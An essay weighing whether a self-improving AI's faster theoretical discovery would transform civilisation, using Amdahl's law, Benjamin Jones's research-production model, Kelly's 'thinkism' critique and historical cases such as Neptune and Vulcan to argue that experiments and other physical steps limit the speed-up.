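# Would faster theoretical discovery by a self-improving AI change civilisation much?

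## What is the argument, and what would count as a large change?

AI systems now produce theoretical results in large numbers. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. The rest of the world looks much the same. New medicines still go through years of trials, and power stations still take years to build. So a once speculative question has become practical: how much would civilisation change if a self-improving AI did theoretical work far faster than people can?

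Theoretical discovery is new knowledge that people or machines reach by reasoning and computation on existing data. Examples include a proof, a hypothesis about why a tumour resists a drug, and a design for a reactor. Testing the tumour or running the reactor falls outside the definition because it produces new data. A self-improving AI does a large part of the research that produces its more capable successors. This research might speed itself up, since a more capable system is also a better researcher. The result is usually called an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less.

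A bottleneck (some economists say "weak link") is a slow, necessary step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of a computer program. If engineers can speed up only the parts that take nine-tenths of the running time, the program will never run more than ten times faster, even if those parts take no time.

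With these terms, the argument that faster theory would change little runs as follows:

1. A self-improving AI would speed up theoretical discovery enormously.
2. A theoretical discovery benefits civilisation only after further steps: people have to test it, build it, approve it and take it into use.
3. Those further steps would not go much faster than they do now.
4. So civilisation would change little.

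The conclusion also assumes that theory takes up only a small share of the time that progress now requires. If biologists spent nine years working out what to test and one year testing it, a machine that did the thinking overnight would bring the result in about one year instead of ten, even though the test itself went no faster. If they spent one year thinking and nine years testing, the same machine would save only one year. The argument therefore depends on how much of the time theory actually takes, which may well differ between drug development and cryptography.

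Someone can accept this argument and still believe that machines will surpass people. It places the bottlenecks between a discovery and its use, so it would hold even if nothing slowed the AI's own improvement. Thorstad, by contrast, doubts that machines will surpass people. He gives five reasons why the intelligence of self-improving systems would not grow as fast as enthusiasts expect, including bottlenecks such as mining materials and building chip factories.

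### From Good's machine to Kelly's "thinkism"

The opposing view goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He set out the steps in an essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop far faster than ever before, and medicine would make "giant strides every month". Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

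Good's best-known statement of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

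That reasoning concerns the growth of intelligence. The step from intelligence to its benefits gets much less attention. In his 1962 essay, Good goes directly from clever machines to the elimination of disease, and so worries about overpopulation, without describing any trials, factories or hospitals in between. He mentions robots as a cause of unemployment, but not as laboratory workers. In a note at the end, the editor cautions that some problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good AI. The example is psychical research, and the note attributes the delay to the difficulty of the problem, without mentioning slow experiments.

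*Thinkism*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his website The Technium, is mainly about slow experiments. Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly grants that such an AI could appear, but says "not much" would happen the day after it did. He says the scenario confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself "thinkism".

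"Thinking is only part of science; maybe even a small part", Kelly writes, and his main example is ageing. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how a cell ages or how telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes) fall off, and that no intelligence could work out the human body just by reading all the scientific literature. Biologists do not yet have the data. To get them, they must experiment on living organisms, whose metabolism runs at its own pace, so results take days, months or years. Similarly, he argues that a superhuman AI could not come up with a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking over every past fission experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects good, fast computer simulations of cells and atoms, but someone still has to check each one against the real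 thing, which takes calendar time.

These examples involve two obstacles, a lack of data and serial delay. Money can partly fix the lack of data, since a rich enough laboratory can run a thousand experiments side by side. Serial delay is waiting time that neither money nor parallel work can shorten, such as the five years needed for a study that follows people for that long. Ageing involves a great deal of serial delay, which makes it Kelly's best case. A fusion reactor or a collider mostly requires construction, which more spending can speed up. Kelly offers no evidence for his claim that the existing literature does not contain the answer. He may be right about ageing, but nobody can know in advance how much a better reader would find in the data that biologists already have.

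In a shorter piece, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds experience, imagination and perseverance to the list of what intelligence lacks, and remarks that scientists who keep repeating an experiment until it works sometimes beat cleverer ones. This argument seems weaker, because a machine that never tires and runs in many copies has plenty of perseverance. It still cannot supply, on its own, the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

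*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the philosophical version of this point, drawing on Francis Bacon's empiricism and Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its conjectures. Researchers propose a hypothesis, test it, and use the result to propose a better one. Physical constraints limit how fast anyone can run the tests, including a superintelligence, and extra laboratories help only up to a point because later discoveries build on earlier ones.

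### What proponents concede, and how they reply

People who take the intelligence explosion seriously now accept much of this. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history. But they also write that even AI systems with superhuman abilities across the board "may not significantly accelerate technological progress", because it takes time to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. This point appears in a paragraph about uncertainties, and elsewhere in the paper they say that such systems could radically accelerate technology, so they accept only that the third premise might be true.

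Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that progress far beyond human-level AI would not guarantee a cure for ageing, which was Kelly's example. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that, besides thinking, research needs physical work, equipment and experiments that researchers must run one after another. As long as these stay scarce, each addition of machine thinking will achieve less than the one before. They still expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

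They can hold both views partly because reasoning can replace some of the later steps. AI researchers could search old data for what people had missed, and in some fields they could run simulations where people now run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention materials science and pharmacokinetics, the study of how a body absorbs and clears a drug. As Kelly remarked, simulations still have to be checked in calendar time, so the time saved depends largely on how often that has to happen. A simulation saves years if it needs only one confirming experiment, but very little if every step needs a new one.

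AI could also speed up the later steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful ones and learning as much as possible from them. Investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, staffed at first by people, perhaps under the direction of AI, and later by robots. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* supports this reply on one point, although its main concern is the limits of intelligence. When tests are expensive, it is worth a great deal to pick the right one, whereas researchers with cheap, quick tests could simply try everything and would have little need for cleverness. The reply is weaker against serial delay, because a better design does not shorten a five-year study, though it may spare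 researchers a second one.

Some discoveries need few or no later steps. A proof is finished once somebody has checked it. A software flaw needs only a repair and an update, and Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted the repairs. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not cap it. They say mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could together make up a century of progress even with no advance in medicine or particle physics. But it is reasonable to question what this average measures, since a hundred years of progress in mathematics with no new medicines might count as a century of progress by some reckonings and still make little difference to patients.

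### Three meanings of a large change

Whether civilisation would change "little" depends on what the change has to exceed, and the disputants often have different thresholds in mind.

The most demanding standard is a tenfold rise in the rate of progress, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "a century in a decade". They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. They take 1.25 per cent a year as the normal growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. At that rate, productivity grows to about three and a half times its starting level in a century. To do the same in ten years, it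 would have to grow by about 13 per cent a year. Economists who write of "explosive growth" usually mean something similar for output as a whole, with the world economy growing by 20 to 30 per cent a year. The bottleneck argument is strong against a claim of this size. If every step in a process is necessary, a single step that takes more than a tenth of the present time, and that nobody can hurry, is enough to rule out a tenfold speed-up.

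A modest but lasting rise in productivity growth is much harder to rule out. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a year instead of 1.25, few people would notice the difference in any one year. After a century, productivity would be about seven times its starting level, and about twice what it would have been at the slower rate. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar view, in which AI is a "normal technology" whose effects are profound, but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt. Kelly seems to expect at least this much, since he hopes that AI will significantly accelerate discovery and denies only that the results will be instant. His essay is a good answer to people who expect immortality within days of the first superhuman AI, but it leaves open what happens over thirty years.

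Quicker theory might only bring each discovery forward by a couple of years, after which new products would arrive at the old rate. That would be a one-time gain rather than a lasting rise in growth. For growth to stay higher, laboratories, regulators and firms would have to keep completing more discoveries each year than they do now.

A change can also be large without adding much to measured output. A cheap drug for a common disease, for example, might barely raise production but greatly improve people's lives. The same is true of harmful changes, and slowness in the steps after discovery can make these worse. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. If factories and clinics will not go faster, that is a reason to expect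 more danger from faster theory in this case.

Political decisions may not speed up either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day but had to deal with the same number of inventions. Power could also shift. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or take pre-emptive action. All of this could happen without a new medicine, a new power station or faster economic growth.

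## How much faster can research go if only the thinking speeds up?

### Amdahl's law

Thorstad's computer program, which can never run more than ten times faster, illustrates Amdahl's law. Engineers use this law to calculate the gain from improving only part of a system. It goes back to Amdahl (1967), who defended the single fast processor against machines that link many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. Some parts of a computation have to run one after another, and extra processors do not speed those up.

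To derive the law, suppose a project takes one unit of time, and thinking takes up a share s of it. If thinking becomes N times faster, it takes s/N, while everything else still takes 1 − s. The speed-up factor, which is the new rate of progress divided by the old one, is therefore 1/((1 − s) + s/N). As N grows without limit, s/N approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − s).

If thinking takes a third of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking makes the project 1.5 times as fast. If it takes half, the limit is 2 times, and if it takes nine-tenths, the limit is 10 times. Most of the gain comes early. When thinking takes nine-tenths of the time, thinking ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times as fast. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would therefore speed up such a project only slightly more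 than one that thinks a hundred times faster.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) imagine a 36-month biomedical project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months in the laboratory. If AI does the cognitive work a hundred times faster, the project takes 12.2 months, which is about three times as fast. They also asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led. Those projects lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive work took 73 per cent of the time. By Amdahl's law, such projects could go at most 3.7 times as fast, however quickly AI did the cognitive work.

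Both figures probably overstate how much of the time is thinking. Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except carrying out the experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, and the researchers named publication as one of the three slowest stages. Much of that stage is waiting. In one study the paper cites, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. If half of the "cognitive" time were spent waiting for other people, thinking would take about 36 per cent of the project and the limit on the speed-up would fall to 1.6. The sample is also small and unusual, since it consists of eight people describing their successful projects.

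*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, but counts some of the thinking as a bottleneck. In its model, the agents take the place of the processors and can share out routine subtasks. The new part of a problem needs human judgement, so adding more agents does not speed it up. A self-improving AI might well take over this part too, so the rest of this section assumes the more favourable case, in which AI can do any thinking it takes on.

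### A model of research with a fixed budget

Amdahl's law leaves out money. A laboratory that no longer has to pay for thinking can spend the savings on something else. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, includes this effect in a model of research. The model can describe a narrow aim, such as finding the structure of one protein, or a broad one, such as raising life expectancy.

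In the model, research is a set of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. The automation share is the fraction that machines perform. Machines include AI as well as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The output of a human task is the number of researchers working on it times their productivity. The output of a machine task is the amount of equipment times its productivity, which can differ from task to task.

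The next step combines the tasks. If r stands for the output of a task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ (theta) is the complementarity parameter. It sets the kind of average, and so the strength of the bottlenecks. When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a very good result on one task makes up for a poor result on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which stays close to the lowest values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst task counts. Jones gives a simple example with two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. If one of them becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite too, but the harmonic average only rises to 2.

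Economists often express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means an elasticity of one half. When the elasticity is below one, every input is essential. Jones points out that Amdahl's law is the harmonic case, where θ is −1, because the times the steps take add up.

Finally, the laboratory has a fixed budget. It takes wages and equipment prices as given, uses machines only where they cost less than people for the same output, and divides its money between the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

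From these assumptions Jones works out what happens when machines become better at the tasks they already do. Let s now stand for the machine share of spending, and suppose that machine productivity rises by a multiple λ. The speed-up factor is

(1 − s(1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

With infinitely able machines, λ^(−b) disappears and the limit is (1 − s)^(−1/b). If θ is −1, then b is one half and the exponent is −2. Official statistics put wages at about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves about a third for everything else, so s is one third. Infinitely able machines would then multiply the rate of progress by (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

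This is one answer to a question that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra progress a task gains from more or better thinking, with everything else held fixed. In Jones's model, the return to a small improvement equals the machine share of spending, so if machines become 1 per cent more productive, progress speeds up by about a third of 1 per cent. The return then falls as the machines improve. By his formula, machines that are ten times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines that are a hundred times as productive make it about twice as fast. Even infinitely productive machines would make it only 2.25 times as fast.

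Even 2.25 is generous, because the third of research spending counted as replaceable by AI also pays for buildings, materials and laboratory equipment. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, Jones finds that infinitely able AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

The results so far assume that people keep all the research tasks they do now, and they change a great deal if AI takes over some of those tasks. With infinitely productive machines, research could go at most 4 times as fast if AI takes over 25 per cent of human tasks, and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90 per cent. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI has taken over about half of them. Beyond that point, the 
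productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Machines must become about a hundred times as productive if AI does 60 per cent of what people do now, but only ten times as productive if it does 80 per cent.

However, automation speeds up progress only a little if the machines are barely better than the people they replace. Jones considers a case in which machines do half of all tasks and account for a third of spending. If they then take over the remaining tasks without becoming more productive, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If the machines had cost as much as people for the same output, half of the tasks would have taken half of the spending, and automating the rest would not have sped up progress.

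Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of a brilliant AI work in parallel. Jones replies that if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done inside a computer, even these millions of copies would not speed research up tenfold.

These factors apply at the start of a surge and may not last. Suppose a field improves some measure by 2 points a year from a level of 100, which is 2 per cent growth. If AI doubles the gain to 4 points a year, growth rises to 4 per cent. But if each further point is just as hard to gain as the last, growth will be back to 2 per cent by the time the measure reaches 200. Jones cites evidence that growth in both the whole economy and computer chips becomes harder to sustain in roughly this way as the level rises, so he expects the first effect of better AI to be larger than the later ones.

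### Why the model allows more than Amdahl's law

Both calculations began with a share of one third, but Amdahl's law gave 1.5 and the model gave 2.25. Jones does not work through this difference, so the explanation below, including the two imaginary projects and the table, is arithmetic based on his formula with θ at −1.

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed monthly budget and a 36-month project, with 12 months spent on thinking and 24 on bench work. In the harmonic case, the best way to divide the budget matches the division of time, so a third of the money pays for thinking and two-thirds for bench work. If thinking becomes instant and free, the bench work still takes 24 months, so the project goes 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law.

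But the laboratory now has a third of its budget left over. Spending this on more technicians and equipment would raise the bench budget by half. If the bench work then goes 1.5 times as fast, it takes 16 months instead of 24. The whole project then takes 16 months instead of 36, so it is 2.25 times as fast. Eliminating the thinking time gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the saved money on bench work gives another 1.5.

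The second gain is available only if money can speed up the remaining work, and money cannot shorten serial delays. If researchers spent the other 24 months waiting for mice to age, the project would still take 24 months once thinking was instant and free, and the speedup factor would again be 1.5.

Most projects mix thinking, bench work and waiting. Suppose that each takes 12 months, that waiting costs almost nothing, and that the laboratory splits its budget equally between thinking and bench work. If thinking becomes instant and free, the laboratory can spend the whole budget on bench work and finish it in six months. The project then takes 18 months instead of 36, so it goes twice as fast. A much larger budget could shorten the bench work further, but the 12 months of waiting would remain, so the project could never go more than three times as fast as it originally did.

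The same reasoning applies to the larger numbers. In every case with infinitely able AI, the speedup depends on the share of present spending that goes to tasks AI does not take over. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of one divided by that share, and the model gives the square of that.

| Tasks that infinitely able AI does | Share of present spending on all other tasks | Factor if the freed money cannot buy speed | Factor in the model |
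|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 3 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

The difference is greatest in the last row. For a 225-fold speed-up, laboratories would have to put fifteen times as much money into the last tenth of human tasks, and those tasks would have to go fifteen times as fast as a result. If those tasks consist mostly of waiting, the speed-up is closer to 15-fold. When money cannot buy speed, AI has to take over about 85 per cent of human tasks, instead of about half, to make research ten times as fast.

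Hebenstreit and colleagues include serial delay in their calculation. Of the 12 laboratory months in their hypothetical project, three are biological processes that nobody can hurry. If AI makes the cognitive work a hundred times faster and robots make the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The three months of biology then make up 83 per cent of the project, up from 8 per cent, so almost no further gain is possible. One of the researchers they consulted cited his or her own study, which measured an effect three months after a treatment.

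A laboratory could also use the freed money to run more slow studies at once. Gustafson's law, a well-known objection to Amdahl's law in computing, holds that people with more processors usually tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies this to AI agents, which could work on more routine problems in the same time. If thinking accounts for a third of the cost of a study and becomes free, the laboratory can start fifteen studies a year for the price of ten. More results then arrive every year, although each study still takes as long to follow its subjects.

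Steps that must happen one after another limit how soon a particular result arrives, but have less effect on how many results arrive each year. Running studies in parallel helps most when they are independent, as when fifteen groups test fifteen unrelated drugs, and much less when each study depends on the result of the last.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results also depend heavily on θ. For infinitely able machines with a machine share of one third, the formula gives progress 2.25 times as fast if θ is −1, 3.4 times as fast if it is −0.5, and 86 times as fast if it is −0.1. In the last case, AI would pass the tenfold mark without taking over any human tasks. At the other extreme, when only the worst task counts, progress is 1.5 times as fast.

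Jones takes his value of θ from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They used a formula for research much like the one in his model to estimate θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how results varied with the people who contributed. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means, roughly, that a brilliant colleague does not make up for a weak one.

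That evidence comes from many fields, but it measures variation in people, not machines. Jones acknowledges this and says that the same principles apply. They may, but two members of a research team differ far less than a person and a machine that is a million times faster, so a value of θ that fits the ordinary range of human ability may not fit the machine. The way colleagues combine also may not show how tasks combine, because a weak colleague might hold up a team for reasons unrelated to the tasks, such as poor communication.

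Jones therefore adds some more general arguments, one of which concerns mistakes. If failure at a single step ruins the whole project, as when a rocket lacks an engine, θ must be zero or less. This is convincing, but it only rules out positive values. θ could still be anywhere between 0 and −1, and the limit falls from infinity at 0 to 2.25 at −1.

His other argument draws on what happened when researchers got machines that were almost infinitely better than people at important tasks. The standard way to analyse data in economics is regression, which requires inverting a matrix (a large table of numbers). Jones estimates that doing this by hand for a single large data set would take him his whole life, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists have not come to understand the economy thousands of times faster. Jones (2026) makes the same point about statistical software in *AI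 in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco branch of the US central bank, though he admits there that it is hard to say how anyone would measure progress in economics. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes greatly improved on the human eye, but astronomers still do not know what dark matter is.

This history makes it hard to believe that θ is close to 1. It is weaker evidence that θ is −1, because the model does not fit the matrix example well. If large regressions had always been an essential task, economists without computers would have had to spend nearly all their time and money on them. Instead, they did small calculations, or none, and chose questions they could answer that way. Large regressions became a normal part of the work only when computing became cheap, so the list of tasks changed with the tools.

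The same could happen with thinking, and this is a serious objection to any estimate based on how research is done now. The model assumes a fixed list of tasks. But if thinking took almost no time, researchers would have good reason to choose methods that need a lot of thought and few experiments, just as economists came to choose questions that need a lot of computing. Over a decade or two, they might find ways around steps that seem essential today. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave this out and estimate only how far AI could speed up existing methods. They say that changes such as replacing biological experiments with simulations are too hard to predict or quantify.

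But reorganisation does not always reduce human work. Jones cites a comment on his paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who looked at particle physics. Computers transformed some of the most important tasks in that field, but people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools create new tasks for them. Economists also reorganised their work around cheap computing, but Jones says the field still did not speed up dramatically. A θ of about −1 therefore seems a reasonable guess for laboratories as they work today, but it is much less certain for research that has had twenty years to adapt to faster thinking.

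### Why mathematics gains more than particle physics

Because of this uncertainty, the model is more useful for comparing fields than for predicting one number for all of science. Jones expects enormous gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains where experiments are a large part of the work, such as particle physics and drug development. The effect on the economy would probably be smaller than these gains within fields, since slow sectors also hold back growth.

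Researchers could measure some of the differences between fields directly, for example by dividing research into small tasks and testing which of them AI can do reliably and more cheaply than a person. Jones gives the example of PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at that time completed 21 per cent. Figures like this go out of date quickly, but anyone can repeat the exercise with newer systems and in other fields.

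The quality of the existing data matters too. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a tool for searching very large numbers of possible combinations, and argue that its value differs by field and stage of research. They contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few anomalies (observations that existing theory cannot explain). They also find that AI helps more with design than with coming up with questions.

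Almost all work in pure mathematics can happen in a computer or a mathematician's head. Suppose AI took over tasks that account for 95 per cent of present spending, and people kept only the rest, such as choosing which problems matter and making sense of the answers. With θ at −1, the model's limit would be a 400-fold speed-up. Even if extra money could not speed up the remaining human work, the limit would be 20-fold. Computers can check many of the proofs that AI now writes. Without this, checking could have been a serious bottleneck, since a mathematician may need months to read a long proof. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks which still need people will become economic bottlenecks, and that this will increase the pressure to automate them.

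Jones thinks AI will most speed up work that people already do entirely on computers, such as writing code and developing algorithms. But particle physicists need accelerators and detectors. These count as machines in the model, but a cleverer AI does not make them much cheaper. If building and running them takes 60 per cent of a field's spending, and AI does everything else perfectly and for free, research can go at most 2.8 times faster. To reach that limit, physicists would have to turn the money they saved into proportionally faster experiments. If construction and data collection take a fixed number of years whatever the budget, Amdahl's limit applies instead. That limit is 1.33 for a field that spends three-quarters of its time building detectors and collecting data.

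## How far can better reasoning replace experiments?

These limits all assume that researchers will still need as many experiments as they do now. If better reasoning let them manage with a tenth as many, experiments would take less of their time and the limits would rise. How many experiments reasoning could replace depends on what they are for, and researchers use them for three purposes.

People use experiments for three purposes. They use them to find facts that nobody knows yet, such as how long a mouse lives on a new diet, and to choose between hypotheses that fit everything known so far. They also use them to check that a design works, as when engineers run a new jet engine for thousands of hours before it carries passengers.

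Reasoning is least able to replace experiments when facts are missing. If existing records don't imply how long certain mice will live, somebody has to keep the mice and find out. Reasoning helps more with choosing between hypotheses. Old observations may already contradict one of them, and if they don't, a good thinker can look for the experiment whose result the hypotheses disagree about most. How far reasoning can replace testing a design depends on how well people understand its parts. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand because they know the relevant laws and materials, but nobody can yet calculate reliably whether a new drug will damage the liver.

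### The case for replacement

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) attributes the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries to time, meaning the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. Human neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. A processor of 2013 could run about 10^14 simple operations in sequence in a day. Where progress depends on a long chain of thoughts, a computer could therefore make a lot of it in a short time.

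Yudkowsky accepts that fast thinkers might have to wait for slow instruments. He says that doubling the speed of every astronomer would only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time, whereas mathematicians are limited by little except their own thinking. He believes that most fields are closer to mathematics, and his evidence is that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, researchers would keep them running overnight, as they do in astronomy and particle physics.

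If a laboratory closes when its staff go home, that shows that people are the bottleneck, but not that their thinking is, since they also do the pipetting and weighing. Some experiments also continue without staff, as when cells grow in an incubator. A laboratory that works 40 hours a week could gain at most a factor of 4.2 by working all 168.

He also argues that people have had little reason to build much faster laboratory equipment while slow human brains used it. Once thinking is fast, he expects people to invest in speeding up whatever holds it back. He concedes that new instruments take longer to build than new software takes to write, so the AI might spend some time waiting. He expects the wait "may not seem very large from outside", but doesn't estimate its length.

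The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The page accepts the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, then lists ways to get by with fewer or quicker tests. One is to realise that earlier observations already contain the answer.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls how Don Swanson connected two separate bodies of medical literature in 1986. Some papers linked fish oil to the thickness of blood, and others linked the thickness of blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and numb. No paper had linked fish oil to Raynaud's. An AI that had read everything might find many such connections. But Swanson's connection was only a hypothesis, and doctors still had to give patients fish oil to see whether it helped.

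Better-chosen experiments could save more. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's essay on "thinkism", suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. For example, suppose that a thousand hypotheses remain and that each experiment has two possible outcomes. Someone who tests the hypotheses one at a time may need 999 experiments, while someone who can always find an experiment that rules out half of those remaining needs only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. Nine experiments can distinguish only 512 cases, so no intelligence could guarantee the answer with fewer than ten. Even ten may not be enough, because noisy experiments need repeating, an experiment that splits the hypotheses evenly may not exist, and the truth may not be on the list.

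Simulation can replace some tests. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that modern AI systems have learned to control robots partly or wholly in simulation. *Think Twice* argues that once experiments have confirmed a model of a process, an AI could run the model millions of times faster than the process itself.

Researchers can also test many designs at once. *Think Twice* describes a screening machine that tested 1,536 compounds simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines. Sometimes engineers can skip the test by building something that works whichever hypothesis is true. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of GPS satellites, whose designers prepared for Einstein to be right or wrong about clocks in orbit.

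Two historical examples are meant to show how much determined people can speed up progress. The Human Genome Project was planned to take fifteen years and took thirteen, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods. The researchers did work on their own bottleneck, but the project went only 1.15 times as fast as planned. The other example, from *Think Twice*, is the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons within about six years. The essay guesses that innovation went three to four times faster than before the war, and admits that the figure is subjective. Governments also spent enormous sums on factories and test sites, so better thinking was only part of the reason.

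### Where reasoning runs out

*Think Twice* also lists inventions that people could have made much earlier. The Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight with people on board was in 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone used a microscope to discover cells. These cases make it likely that we are missing things too. But everything needed was already available in each of them, so we cannot infer from them how often that is true.

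The essay concludes from another example that breakthroughs may need much less data than we think. In one study, half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 42 pixels, which holds about 168 bits of information. But nobody could have drawn him from those 168 bits alone. The respondents recognised him because they had seen him before and already had a lot of data about his face.

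Chaotic systems, such as the weather, set a firmer limit, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement would add the same again. Better reasoning could extract more information from the measurements, but it could not recover detail that they don't contain.

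Simulations need data too. AI models now forecast the weather well over short periods, but Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, attributes this to more than fifty years of work on simulators and on ways to combine them with sensor readings. In turbulence, which he studies, he says even the goal is unclear. That makes it hard to train an AI to do better, since training works best when success is clear and easy to check. He accepts that more intelligence might produce tools that get round physical bottlenecks in ways nobody can yet imagine.

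Finally, some processes run at their own speed. Kelly's example was the metabolism of a cell. *Think Twice* answers that people could build chemical networks that imitate the cell but run faster. That may be possible, but Kelly's point about simulations applies to such an imitation too. The essay's better reply is that a treatment for ageing might only have to repair damage faster than it builds up, which could require much less than a full understanding of the cell. So reasoning can sometimes reduce how much we need to learn from experiments, even when it cannot make them faster.

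### Neptune, Vulcan and the long wait for the Higgs boson

The discovery of Neptune is the best-known success of pure calculation. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. His letter reached the Berlin Observatory on 23 September, and that night Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. Checking the prediction took only one night because the telescope and decades of measurements of Uranus already existed.

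Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also departs from Newton's theory. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it did not exist. The fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Le Verrier had used much the same reasoning both times, and astronomers needed telescopes to learn that he was right only the first time.

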